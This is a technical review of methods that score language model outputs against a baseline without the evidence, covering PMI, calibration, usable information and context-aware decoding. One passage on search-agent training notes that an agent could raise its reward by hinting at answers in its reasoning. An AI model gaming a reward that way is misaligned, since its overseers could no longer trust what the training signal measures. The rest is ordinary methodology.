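# Scoring a Model's Output Against What It Would Say Without the Evidence

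## What does it mean to discount what a model would have said anyway?

A language model that answers a question about a document draws on the document and also on what it learned in training, and the two can disagree. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave an example. They supplied LLaMA, a model that Meta released that year, with a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. LLaMA answered "Two". That had been the right answer from 1986 until December 2022, and Shi and colleagues put the mistake down partly to out-of-date training data. (Three is still right: Argentina lost the 2026 final, according to PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026).)

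A simple way to look for such mistakes is to score each possible answer with and without the document, and discount whatever the two scores have in common. If "two" already scored high without the document, its high score with the document is little evidence that the document supports it. If "three" scored low without the document but much higher with it, the increase came from the document. Context-aware decoding, proposed by Shi and colleagues, uses this comparison to generate text. Other researchers build it into training rewards, so that a model is rewarded only for what the evidence added. Researchers also use it to test whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer, and to measure how much of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) a model can get right by guessing or from memory.

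### From probabilities to the log-ratio

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the earlier tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of an answer is zero if the model is certain to give it and falls as the answer becomes less likely. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.50 is −0.69, and that of 0.05 is −3.00. Long answers have lower log-probabilities because they contain more tokens, so many methods divide by the number of tokens.

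The evidence is the part of the input an output ought to depend on. In the World Cup case it is the document, and in other cases it is an image, a question, or a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). The prior is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible outputs without the evidence. The baseline is the score a particular answer gets without the evidence, usually from the same model, though some methods use a different one.

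A prior in this sense reflects how common a phrase is, as well as beliefs about the world. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but it gets a low probability because a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and more common strings such as "bathtub" take most of the probability available for the right idea. The low probability therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is wrong about baths.

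Write x for the question, e for the evidence and y for a candidate answer. The log-ratio of y is its log-probability with the evidence minus its baseline:

log p(y | x, e) − log p(y | x)

The score is positive if the evidence made the answer more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if it changed nothing. This quantity is also called pointwise mutual information. Linguists know it from Church and Hanks, who used it in 1990 to find words that occur together more often than by chance. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recounts their results, which paired "drink" with "coffee" and "answer" with "telephone".

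Bayes' rule gives the log-ratio a second reading. The rule is

p(y | x, e) = p(e | x, y) × p(y | x) / p(e | x)

and dividing both sides by p(y | x) and taking logarithms yields

log p(y | x, e) − log p(y | x) = log p(e | x, y) − log p(e | x)

The left side is how much the evidence changes the probability of the answer y. The right side is how much more probable the evidence becomes if we assume the answer is y. The last term is the same for every candidate, so ranking answers by log-ratio is equivalent to ranking them by p(e | x, y), which is how well each answer explains the evidence. The ranking doesn't depend on how likely each answer was before the evidence. *On the Symmetry of Evidential Support* (Molnar, 2026) collects seven proofs of the simpler underlying fact that one event is evidence for a second exactly when the second is evidence for the first.

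Some invented numbers for the World Cup question show what the subtraction does.

| Answer | Probability without the document | Probability with the document | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| three | 0.05 | 0.40 | +2.08 |
| other | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.92 |

With the document in place, the model still ranks "two" first, so a system that outputs the most probable answer gets the question wrong. The log-ratio ranks "three" first by a wide margin, because the document made that answer eight times as probable and made both alternatives less probable. Without the document, the model favours "two" over "three" by 14 to 1. The document shifts those odds towards "three" by a factor of 11.2, which leaves "two" ahead by 1.25 to 1, or 0.50 to 0.40. The document therefore changed the model's probabilities a lot, but not quite enough to overcome its strong prior for "two".

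How often real models answer from memory instead of the supplied evidence depends a good deal on the test. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), early experiments swapped one name for another in a passage and found that models tended to answer from memory. Later work attributed this to the crude swaps, because models readily accepted coherent contrary evidence. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models and found both tendencies. Larger models relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and memorised answers. But when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced a bare false statement, the answer in the passage became more probable in all 31 models. The phrasing of the question alone could shift the balance by tens of percentage points. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the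 Input* (2026) found only a mild conflict in a task where models write sentences from supplied data. Outputs for counterfactual data scored 0.05 points lower than outputs for true data on a five-point scale. With a different AI judge, the gap was three to four times as large.

The Bayes identity holds if all four probabilities come from one coherent distribution, but a language model's probabilities aren't guaranteed to. *MORSE* (2026), a method for compressing retrieved texts, scores each text by how much it raises the probability of the user's query. Because coherence isn't guaranteed, it describes this score only as similar to pointwise mutual information.

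*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely models' updates follow the theorem. In one item, the candidates for someone's favourite author are Shakespeare and Austen, and the evidence is the person's remark that they prefer reading social observers. The paper uses the model's probability of the remark given each candidate to calculate how far the odds between the two should shift, then compares this with the actual shift. Over 6,460 comparisons per model, the correlation between the expected and actual shifts ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. The actual shifts were less than half as large as the models' own probabilities implied. Coherence rose with size, and the test included no models above 15 billion parameters and none trained as assistants, so current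 models may well do better. Still, the two sides of the identity are best treated as related measurements that can differ, and it matters which one a method computes.

### Generic replies in dialogue

Speech recognition researchers were using mutual information as a training objective in the 1980s. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) applied it to the problem of chatbots giving the same dull replies to everything. The paper's model, trained on 20 million pairs of film subtitles, ranked "I don't know" as the best reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?". Four stock phrases made up 32% of its replies on the subtitle data.

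Such a reply is fairly probable after almost any message, so it wins whenever the specific replies split the remaining probability among themselves. Read in the other direction it does badly. As *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains, "I don't know" can follow anything, and so it gives hardly any clue to the message that came before it. Li and colleagues therefore scored replies by

log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

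where λ is the subtraction strength, the number that sets how heavily the baseline counts. At zero the formula gives the ordinary score, and at one it gives the full log-ratio. By Bayes' rule the same ranking comes from (1 − λ) log p(reply | message) + λ log p(message | reply), which makes a partial subtraction a weighted compromise between how probable a reply is and how well it explains the message. It need not be a heavy one to change the outcome. In the World Cup table, a strength of 0.09 is already enough to put "three" ahead of "two".

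Direct subtraction penalised good grammar as well as dullness, because fluent sentences also have a high baseline, and some ungrammatical replies slipped through. Li and colleagues dealt with this by penalising only the first few words. They also tried a second version, which generates a long list of candidates in the usual way and then reorders it by how well each reply predicts the message. On Twitter conversations, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with replies that people wrote, rose from 4.31 for the ordinary model to 4.86 with subtraction and 5.22 with reordering. On film dialogue, subtraction did best, scoring 1.74 against 1.28 for the ordinary model and 1.44 for reordering, which had only a list of mostly dull candidates to choose from.

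Human judges also preferred the reordered replies, by a small but statistically clear margin. These results are good evidence that the replies became more specific, but weaker evidence that they became better, because the judges were instructed to prefer specific replies and the Twitter test set favoured interesting ones. Some of the new top candidates also answered the question poorly, such as "Blue!" for "What is your name?" and the third candidate for "How old are you?", which was "Long."

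### Measuring influence and choosing an answer

The subtraction favours the reply "Blue!" because few messages would prompt it, but whether it is a good answer to the question is a separate matter. Philosophers of science have long drawn this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) contrasts confirmation as "firmness", how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, with confirmation as relevance, how much the evidence raised its probability. Its example is a very rare disease. Suppose a positive test raises the probability of the disease from 0.001 to 0.02. The log-ratio is +3.00 for the disease and −0.02 for its absence, so the test clearly supports the disease. The patient is still almost certainly healthy, and a doctor who diagnosed by log-ratio would be ignoring the base rate.

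*Truth in Contrast* (2026) estimates from a model's probabilities whether a text is factual. It separates the two quantities by writing the log-odds that the text is factual as the log-evidence plus the prior log-odds. The same sum for "three" against "two" in the World Cup table is 2.42 − 2.64 = −0.22. The log-evidence, 2.42, is enough to measure how far the document shifted the model toward "three". Choosing an answer also requires deciding what to do with the prior log-odds, −2.64, and that decision depends on where the prior came from.

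For Argentina's titles the prior was out of date, so discounting it helps. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) sets up the opposite case by giving models fluent news passages, each with a false answer planted in it. The prompt allowed the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge. On events after its knowledge cutoff, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer 92.0% of the time. On questions about earlier events, most of which it could answer correctly without a passage, it gave the planted answer 42.7% of the time. On those earlier events, the prior protected the model from error, and subtracting it would have pushed towards the planted answers.

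Measurement avoids that decision but has its own difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the log-ratio as one of several measures of relevance and reports some consensus that the objections to it are compelling. In practice, it matters that the highest possible log-ratio depends on the prior. An answer with a prior probability of 0.70 cannot score above 0.36 even if the evidence makes it certain, while one with a prior of 0.05 can reach 3.00. A low score may therefore mean that the model did not use the evidence, or only that it already gave the right answer a high probability.

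Researchers also summarise the shift over all answers. The persuasion score in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) averages the log-ratios, weighting each answer by its probability with the evidence, which gives 0.57 for the World Cup table. This measures how far the document moved the model, but not in which direction. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) adds direction by measuring movement towards a chosen target. For finished answers, *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) averages the log-ratio over the tokens of each sentence. If a sentence is about as probable without the source as with it, the source may not support it.

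Tests of reasoning and checks of benchmarks belong with these measurements, whereas text generation has to choose what to write. Training rewards both measure and influence that choice. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) scores the documents a search agent finds by how probable they make the reference answer. It excludes the agent's reasoning from the calculation because the agent could otherwise raise its score by hinting at answers there. The score is a measurement, but training makes the behaviour that earned it more frequent, so any flaw in the measurement affects what the model learns to do.

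## What should be removed from the input to get the baseline?

The subtraction discounts whatever the model can predict from the input that remains after the evidence is removed. In the World Cup example, if we delete only the document, the question remains, so the baseline reflects what the model learned about Argentina in training. If we also deleted the question, the baseline would reflect little more than how common the word "two" is, and the log-ratio would count what the model learned in training as part of the document's contribution.

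Deleting the document also shortens the prompt and sets a different kind of task, so the log-ratio includes the effect of having any document at all. Replacing the document with a neutral string such as "N/A" keeps the prompt's layout. Replacing it with an irrelevant document, such as a report on a tennis match, also keeps the length and style, which isolates what the original document in particular contributed. Masking only the years in the original document isolates the effect of the years.

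The baseline can also come from a different model. If a smaller model reads the same document, the difference between the two models' scores reflects the larger model's extra ability, which some text-generation methods use. A partial-input model, trained without the evidence, shows how well the output can be guessed from the rest of the input, and the difference shows what the evidence adds.

### Domain-conditional PMI

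Holtzman and colleagues, who gave the "whirlpool bath" example, wanted to score each option in a multiple-choice test by how much the question raised its probability. This required the option's probability without the question, but they found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave wildly varying estimates of it. Training had not prepared these models to estimate how likely an excerpt is with nothing before it, and many answer options are very rare on the web.

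Their solution was to keep a short piece of the prompt, usually its ending, which they called the domain premise. The method, domain-conditional PMI, scores an option y for a prompt x by

log p(y | x) − log p(y | x_domain)

For the prompt "The bar closed because", the baseline keeps only "because", which is called the domain premise. Given the full prompt, GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to "it was crowded" than to "it was 3 AM", although bars usually close at a fixed hour. But "it was crowded" is also more probable after "because" alone, and once the score adjusts for that, "it was 3 AM" ranks higher. For a test of common-sense questions, the domain premise was "? the answer is:".

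The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) on five of the tests shows both gains and losses, in percent:

| Test | Highest probability | Highest log-probability per token | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
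| HellaSwag (ending a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The method did best or tied on 10 of the 16 test sets with this model, and on more with most smaller models. Holtzman and colleagues suspected that the right answers in ARC Easy are often stock phrases, which are probable under any prompt. In HellaSwag, wrong endings tend to be strange even without the passage, so an ending's probability without the passage is already a clue. In both cases, subtracting the baseline removed useful information.

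Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, confirmed that subtracting the baseline helps when the prompt doesn't list the answer options. When the prompt does list them, a model is much less likely to spread its probability over other wordings, and the subtraction generally lowered accuracy for models that benefit from seeing the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore expected the method to matter less as models trained to follow instructions became common, which they now are.

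Models still have difficulty estimating base rates. In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 to state probabilities for which human data exist. In a word-association experiment, 94% of people who saw "shove" answered "push", but "push" made up 0.05% of answers overall. A model may have learned how common "push" is in English but not how often people say it in such experiments, so the baseline prompt included four examples from the dataset. Even with these examples, replacing Claude's estimated base rates with the true ones raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual PMI from 0.70 to 0.88. On a set of Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.65. On a three-label task, where base rates account for little of the variation in PMI, the replacement made essentially no difference.

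Another option is to avoid the baseline by computing the other side of the Bayes identity. *GEN-Z* (Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov, 2023) classified film reviews by how probable each review was given a description of each label. With the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and one description per label, this method reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 87.1, compared with 75.7 for the label's PMI. If the model's probabilities had been coherent, the two methods would have chosen the same labels. Part of the gap may be due to the PMI version's baseline, a bare start-of-text token, which is close to the empty prompt that Holtzman and colleagues had found unreliable.

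### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, dealt with a bias that comes partly from the prompt. When they showed GPT-3 a few labelled examples and asked it to label a new text, it favoured labels that were common in its training data, frequent among the examples or near the end of the prompt. After three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

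Contextual calibration estimates this bias by keeping the examples and replacing the new text with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would rate "N/A" as 50% positive, but with one two-example prompt GPT-3 rated it 61.8% positive. The method then divides each label's probability by the content-free one:

score(label) = p(label | examples, text) / p(label | examples, "N/A")

A review that GPT-3 rates 60% positive scores 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so its label becomes negative. In effect, the threshold for calling a review positive moves from 50% to 61.8%. This score ranks labels in the same order as the log-ratio at full subtraction strength.

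On AG News, a task of sorting news stories into four topics, calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 with four examples from 61.0% to 85.9%. Calibration had little to correct on film reviews with eight examples, where accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%.

The choice of content-free input also mattered. For film reviews with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." The string "abc" reached 77.5% on film reviews but was the worst choice on AG News. All the strings beat no calibration, but how well a string will work can't be predicted from the string itself. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", a mask symbol and the empty string, which was the best option on AG News and close to the best on film reviews.

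One reason for the differences is that "N/A" isn't really free of content. Fei, Hou and colleagues found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) that calibrating with it biased GPT-J towards the positive label on sentiment tasks. Zhou, Wan and colleagues observed in *Batch Calibration* (2023) that when a task compares two sentences, both become "N/A", and a model may predict that one follows from the other because they are identical.

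Fei and colleagues replaced the string with random words from the texts to be classified, matched to the texts' average length, and averaged the results over 20 such samples. For one set of tweets, GPT-J gave "neutral" and "hate" about equal probability when the input was random English words, but gave "hate" 95% when the words came from the tweets. The two labels were nearly balanced in the data, so this was a bias to remove. Using a badly chosen baseline was much worse than using none. Across three tweet datasets, with no labelled examples in the prompt, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's average F1 score from 56.0 to 30.9, while the new baseline raised it to 65.9.

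Zhou and colleagues used real inputs instead of artificial ones. Their baseline for a label is its average probability over a batch of texts from the task, which amounts to comparing each text with the others. This method had the best average accuracy of the calibration methods they compared on 13 classification tasks with Google's PaLM 2. It works if the batch contains a reasonable mix of labels. If nearly every text is hateful, the high average for "hate" is correct, and subtracting it would cause errors.

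Content-free inputs can also be visual. *Zero-MELO* (2026), which addresses the recognition of small gestures, subtracts the score each label gets with a blank visual input. This made the model's answers less concentrated on a few labels, which suggests that the concentration came largely from the model's prior over labels, and that the model had been using visual information that was obscured in its raw scores.

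### Training a predictor for the missing input

Blank inputs and "N/A" reviews are also rare in training data, so the model's output probabilities may reflect the unfamiliar input more than its prior. If this lowers the baseline probability, the log-ratio rises without any contribution from the evidence.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested how unusual such inputs are for a version of Google's Gemma trained to follow instructions. When the researchers erased important words, masked them or blocked the model's attention to them, a detector often flagged the result as unlike normal inputs. Replacing the words with fluent text from another model avoided this. Another remedy is to train the model on inputs with words removed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021)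 reports that models trained this way handled such inputs much better than standard models did, whichever removal method the researchers used.

The theory of usable information builds this remedy into its definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, started from an encrypted message. In Shannon's information theory, it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader who cannot break the code can't use any of it. They therefore defined information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

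I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log p(y) that any predictor in V can achieve when given the input X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any can achieve without it. Each term uses the best predictor for its own case, so the baseline comes from a predictor suited to having no input. The definition also requires that predictors be able to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is Shannon's mutual information.

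Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned this into a score for single examples, called pointwise V-information:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

To compute the score, they fine-tuned (trained further) one copy of a model, g′, on inputs with their correct labels. They fine-tuned a second copy, g, on the same labels with an empty string in place of every input, so that it learned how common each label is. If there are three equally common labels, g gives each a probability of 1/3. If g′ gives the correct label 0.90, the input provides 1.43 bits of information about the label. If g′ gives the correct label only 0.10, the score is −1.74 bits, and the model would have done better on that example by ignoring the input. Some of the lowest-scoring examples in the benchmarks were mislabeled.

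The same method can measure how much one part of an input contributes, by giving the baseline model everything except that part. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses this conditional form to test datasets for unwanted shortcuts. In a related test, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words carried most of the usable information about the labels in a popular hate-speech dataset.

Training two models takes more compute than editing a prompt, and overfitting can distort the scores. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, the estimates were lowest after ten passes through the training data, though accuracy had barely declined. A trained baseline is more useful for judging a dataset, because it shows how well the labels can be guessed without the input. To explain why a particular model gave an answer, it is more useful to know what that model itself would have guessed without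 the input.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, introduced a version that needs no fine-tuning. They prompted the model with several labelled examples for the main score, and with the same labels but blank inputs for the baseline. The blank examples show the model what the task looks like without inputs. However, the scores depended on which examples were in the prompt. The median correlation between scores from different sets of examples was 0.71, but 23% of the correlations were below 0.3.

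### Hints of the evidence in the baseline

A baseline can also retain too much. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that order search results by how strongly a model's attention links the query to each document. Attention depends partly on a document's position in the prompt, so these systems run the model again with "N/A" as the query and subtract the new scores from the original ones. These scores aren't log-probabilities, but the reason for subtracting is the same. With Gemma-3-4B on a set of scientific claims, subtraction improved ranking quality from 0.580 to 0.649 on a scale from 0 to 1.

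The standard baseline worked poorly when the prompt also contained a long description of the user and what they were looking for. It removes the query but keeps this description, which is enough to identify many of the relevant documents. Those documents therefore scored high in both runs, and the subtraction cancelled out their scores. Ranking quality was 0.578 with no subtraction, 0.275 with the standard baseline, and 0.825 with a baseline that removed the description as well.

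Removing more can also make the ranking worse. In another test, all the queries shared one short instruction, which carried little information about which documents were relevant. With the model Qwen3-4B, ranking quality was 0.809 when the baseline kept that instruction and 0.293 when it didn't. Karypis and colleagues proposed mixing the two baselines and choosing the proportions using a small set of examples with known answers.

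### Long answers

Small errors in the baseline add up over the tokens of an answer. Suppose an odd baseline prompt lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05. A three-token answer gains 0.15 from the subtraction and a 200-token answer gains 10, even if the evidence supports neither. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this advantage, but then one decisive token, such as a date, hardly affects the score of a long answer.

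Dividing by length may itself discount part of the prior. Holtzman and colleagues pointed out that the usual way of splitting text into tokens makes most tokens about equally frequent, so a string's token count roughly indicates how improbable it is. The length of the substitute text matters too. Fei and colleagues found that random text used as a baseline needed to be similar in length to the input.

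### Choosing a baseline

| Purpose | Baseline | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how far a document changed a model's answer | The same prompt without the document, or with an unrelated one of similar length | The altered prompt is unusual, which distorts the baseline |
| Choose between differently worded options | Each option after a short domain premise | Useful prior knowledge is lost, as on ARC Easy |
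| Correct a classifier's preference for one label | Random words from the task's texts, or the average over real inputs | The preference is right because the labels are unbalanced |
| Isolate one part of the input | Everything except that part | The remaining text hints at what is missing |
| Measure what inputs add to the best possible guess | A separate model trained without them | The result describes the dataset more than any deployed model |
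| Isolate what a larger model does better | A smaller model with the same evidence | The difference doesn't show what the evidence added |

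## Does subtracting the baseline make generated text follow its source?

The log-ratio can rank a short list of candidate answers, but free-form generation has no such list. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed for cases like the World Cup question, therefore applies the subtraction to each token as the model writes. This makes text follow a document more closely when the document contradicts the model's memory, but it often makes answers worse when the two agree. Much of the later work is about limiting that damage.

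### Context-aware decoding

For each new token, the method runs the model twice. One run reads the document, the question and the answer so far. The other reads the same text without the document. Each run gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which the softmax function would normally turn into a probability. Context-aware decoding first combines the two sets of logits:

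new probabilities = softmax[(1 + α) × logits with the document − α × logits without it]

It then picks a token using the new probabilities, adds it to both inputs and starts again. α is the subtraction strength, and when α is zero the formula gives ordinary decoding. The second run roughly doubles the computation.

In terms of probabilities, the formula raises each token's probability with the document to the power 1 + α, divides that by its probability without the document raised to the power α, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose each World Cup answer is a single token. At α = 1, "two" gets 0.50² / 0.70 = 0.36, "three" gets 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.20, and the other answers get 0.10² / 0.25 = 0.04. After rescaling, "three" rises from 0.40 to 0.89 and "two" falls from 0.50 to 0.10. At α = 0.5, "three" rises only to 0.70.

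The subtraction is weaker than it looks. With strength α, it ranks tokens in the same order as the dialogue formula, log p(with the document) − λ log p(without it), when λ = α / (1 + α). A strength of 1 therefore corresponds to λ = 0.5, and no finite α gives the full log-ratio, where λ = 1.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models from the OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families, with about 3 to 30 billion parameters. They set α to 0.5 for summarising news articles and to 1 for tasks where the input conflicts with the model's memory. One such task, MemoTrap, asks for an unusual ending to a proverb, such as "early" after "Better late than". Another, NQ-Swap, replaces the correct name in each passage with a random one. Its passages come from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages that answer them. The table gives exact-match scores, the percentage of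 answers identical to the reference.

| Test | LLaMA-30B, ordinary | LLaMA-30B, context-aware | FLAN-T5 11B, ordinary | FLAN-T5 11B, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| NQ-Swap | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Natural Questions | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

With the subtraction, LLaMA-30B followed the altered passages nearly four times as often. But NQ-Swap counts the random name in the passage as the right answer, so a method scores higher by suppressing the model's memory, and the test can't measure the harm this does when a document is wrong. On the unaltered questions, only FLAN-T5 did worse with the subtraction, and the losses were small. The score of its 3-billion-parameter version also fell, from 81.8 to 80.3. Shi and colleagues attributed the losses to FLAN-T5's training on Natural Questions, but later experiments found losses in other models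 too.

The summaries also improved in all eight models. For LLaMA-30B, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, rose from 25.8 to 31.8, and a measure of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. However, the summaries were generated by top-p sampling, which draws each token at random from the most likely ones. Multiplying the logits by 1 + α tends to concentrate probability on the top tokens, so the summaries may have improved partly because they were less random.

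Results in *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) support this concern. Just switching Llama3-70B from top-p sampling to greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, raised ROUGE-L on one of the same news datasets by 6.0 points, as much as LLaMA-30B had gained from context-aware decoding. With greedy decoding throughout, the subtraction no longer improved Llama3-70B's summaries on that dataset. They scored 24.8 with the subtraction and 24.9 without it.

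Subtracting the baseline still helped with topic-focused summaries of meetings and interviews. Their factual consistency rose from 76.7 to 83.9, and from 61.2 to 73.6 when the topic was a minor one in the transcript. The instruction-tuned version of the same model gained only 1.3 points overall. In one example, the subtraction led a model to copy a sentence from a council meeting transcript and then invent a speech by the city manager.

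### Subtracting a weaker model

Context-aware decoding adapted *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a method that subtracts the scores of a different, smaller model and was intended to stop language models from repeating themselves or drifting off topic. Small models have these faults more often than large ones, so the method generates text from the difference between the scores of a large "expert" and a small "amateur", such as versions of OPT with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. In a passage that had already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, the expert gave repeats of those words a higher probability than the correct continuation, "1961", which received only 0.1. The amateur gave "1961" a much lower probability than the expert did, so subtracting the amateur's scores favoured "1961".

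Ranking tokens by the difference alone can favour nonsense. At the same point in the passage, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but their log-ratio is 10.6, higher than that of any sensible continuation. The difference can also rank the right token too low when that token is obvious. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its log-ratio is almost zero and many bad continuations score higher.

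The plausibility constraint deals with both cases by dropping unlikely tokens before the subtraction. It keeps a token y only if

p_expert(y | text so far) ≥ β × max_w p_expert(w | text so far)

where the right side is a fraction β of the probability of the expert's favourite token. The method then picks from the remaining tokens by log p_expert(y) − log p_amateur(y). With β at 0.1, the value in the paper, a favourite with probability 0.60 rules out every token below 0.06, which removes "NetMessage". A favourite with probability 0.99 rules out everything else, so "orn" wins whatever its log-ratio. (The paper writes this cutoff as α, but it is a different quantity from the subtraction strength.)

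The constraint is essential to the method. Removing it lowered GPT-2 XL's score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, from 0.92 to 0.01. When the constraint was in place, human raters preferred the contrastive text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling.

Context-aware decoding has no such cutoff, but it gives more weight to the full-input model, which provides some protection that weakens as α grows. At α = 1, its formula would give "NetMessage" a score of −9.1, well below the −2.3 of a token with a probability of 0.1 in both runs.

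In the main expert–amateur experiments, the amateur saw only the last token of the prompt, so the subtraction also rewarded text that depended on the earlier tokens. But giving the amateur the whole prompt made little difference to human ratings of coherence. When Li, Holtzman and colleagues tried the method on summarisation, with a small summarisation model as the amateur, ROUGE scores fell below those of ordinary search, because both models' most likely summaries were already good and the subtraction penalised what they shared.

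### Varying the strength token by token

Wang and colleagues found that context-aware decoding reorders a model's likely next tokens even when the document agrees with the model's memory. In that case, the runs with and without the document should match, and the subtraction should have no effect at any strength. They compared the order of Llama3-70B's top 20 tokens before and after the subtraction. The rank correlation was 0.57 when the document agreed with the model's memory and 0.56 when it conflicted, so the subtraction reordered the tokens about equally in both cases. One possible reason is that the prompts differed in more than the document. The full prompt included an instruction to use only the references, while the baseline prompt only had an instruction to answer the question.

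On five question-answering tests without planted conflicts, this disturbance left context-aware decoding at α = 1 an average of 18.6 points below greedy decoding across four models without instruction training. Even with the strength tuned for each test, the method averaged 59.2 for Llama3-8B, compared with 62.9 for greedy decoding, so the best strength on those tests was zero.

Wang and colleagues' AdaCAD method sets α separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs. The divergence measures how far each probability distribution is from the average of the two. It is zero if they are identical and one if they have no token in common. For the World Cup table it is about 0.15, which puts "three" narrowly ahead of "two", by 0.49 to 0.43. Long texts tend to begin with generic words on which the two runs agree, so for summaries AdaCAD keeps α at 0.3 or above.

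Wang and colleagues report that AdaCAD scored an average of 14.2 points higher than context-aware decoding on six question-answering tests, but only 2.4 points higher than greedy decoding. Nearly all of the gain over greedy decoding came from NQ-Swap, where AdaCAD scored about 13 points higher. On the other five tests, the average gain was 0.2 points. AdaCAD therefore avoided most of the harm of subtracting the baseline at a fixed strength, but rarely improved on greedy decoding. For instruction-tuned versions of the models, average scores over the six tests were 56.2 for greedy decoding, 56.2 for context-aware decoding and 56.9 for AdaCAD.

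COIECD looks for conflict in individual tokens. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, reasoned that if a document agrees with what a model knows, the model could have written it. The tokens it favours should then be about as surprising as the model's own text usually is. COIECD measures a token's surprise as its negative log-probability with the document. It compares this with the entropy of the run without the document, which is the average surprise to expect there. It treats tokens outside a band around the expected value as signs of conflict and uses a different score for each group:

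- Inside the band: log p(without the document) + α × log-ratio
- Outside the band: log p(with the document) + α × log-ratio

The experiments used α = 1. The first line then reduces to log p(with the document), which is ordinary decoding, and the second becomes context-aware decoding at full strength. In effect, COIECD subtracts the baseline only for suspicious tokens.

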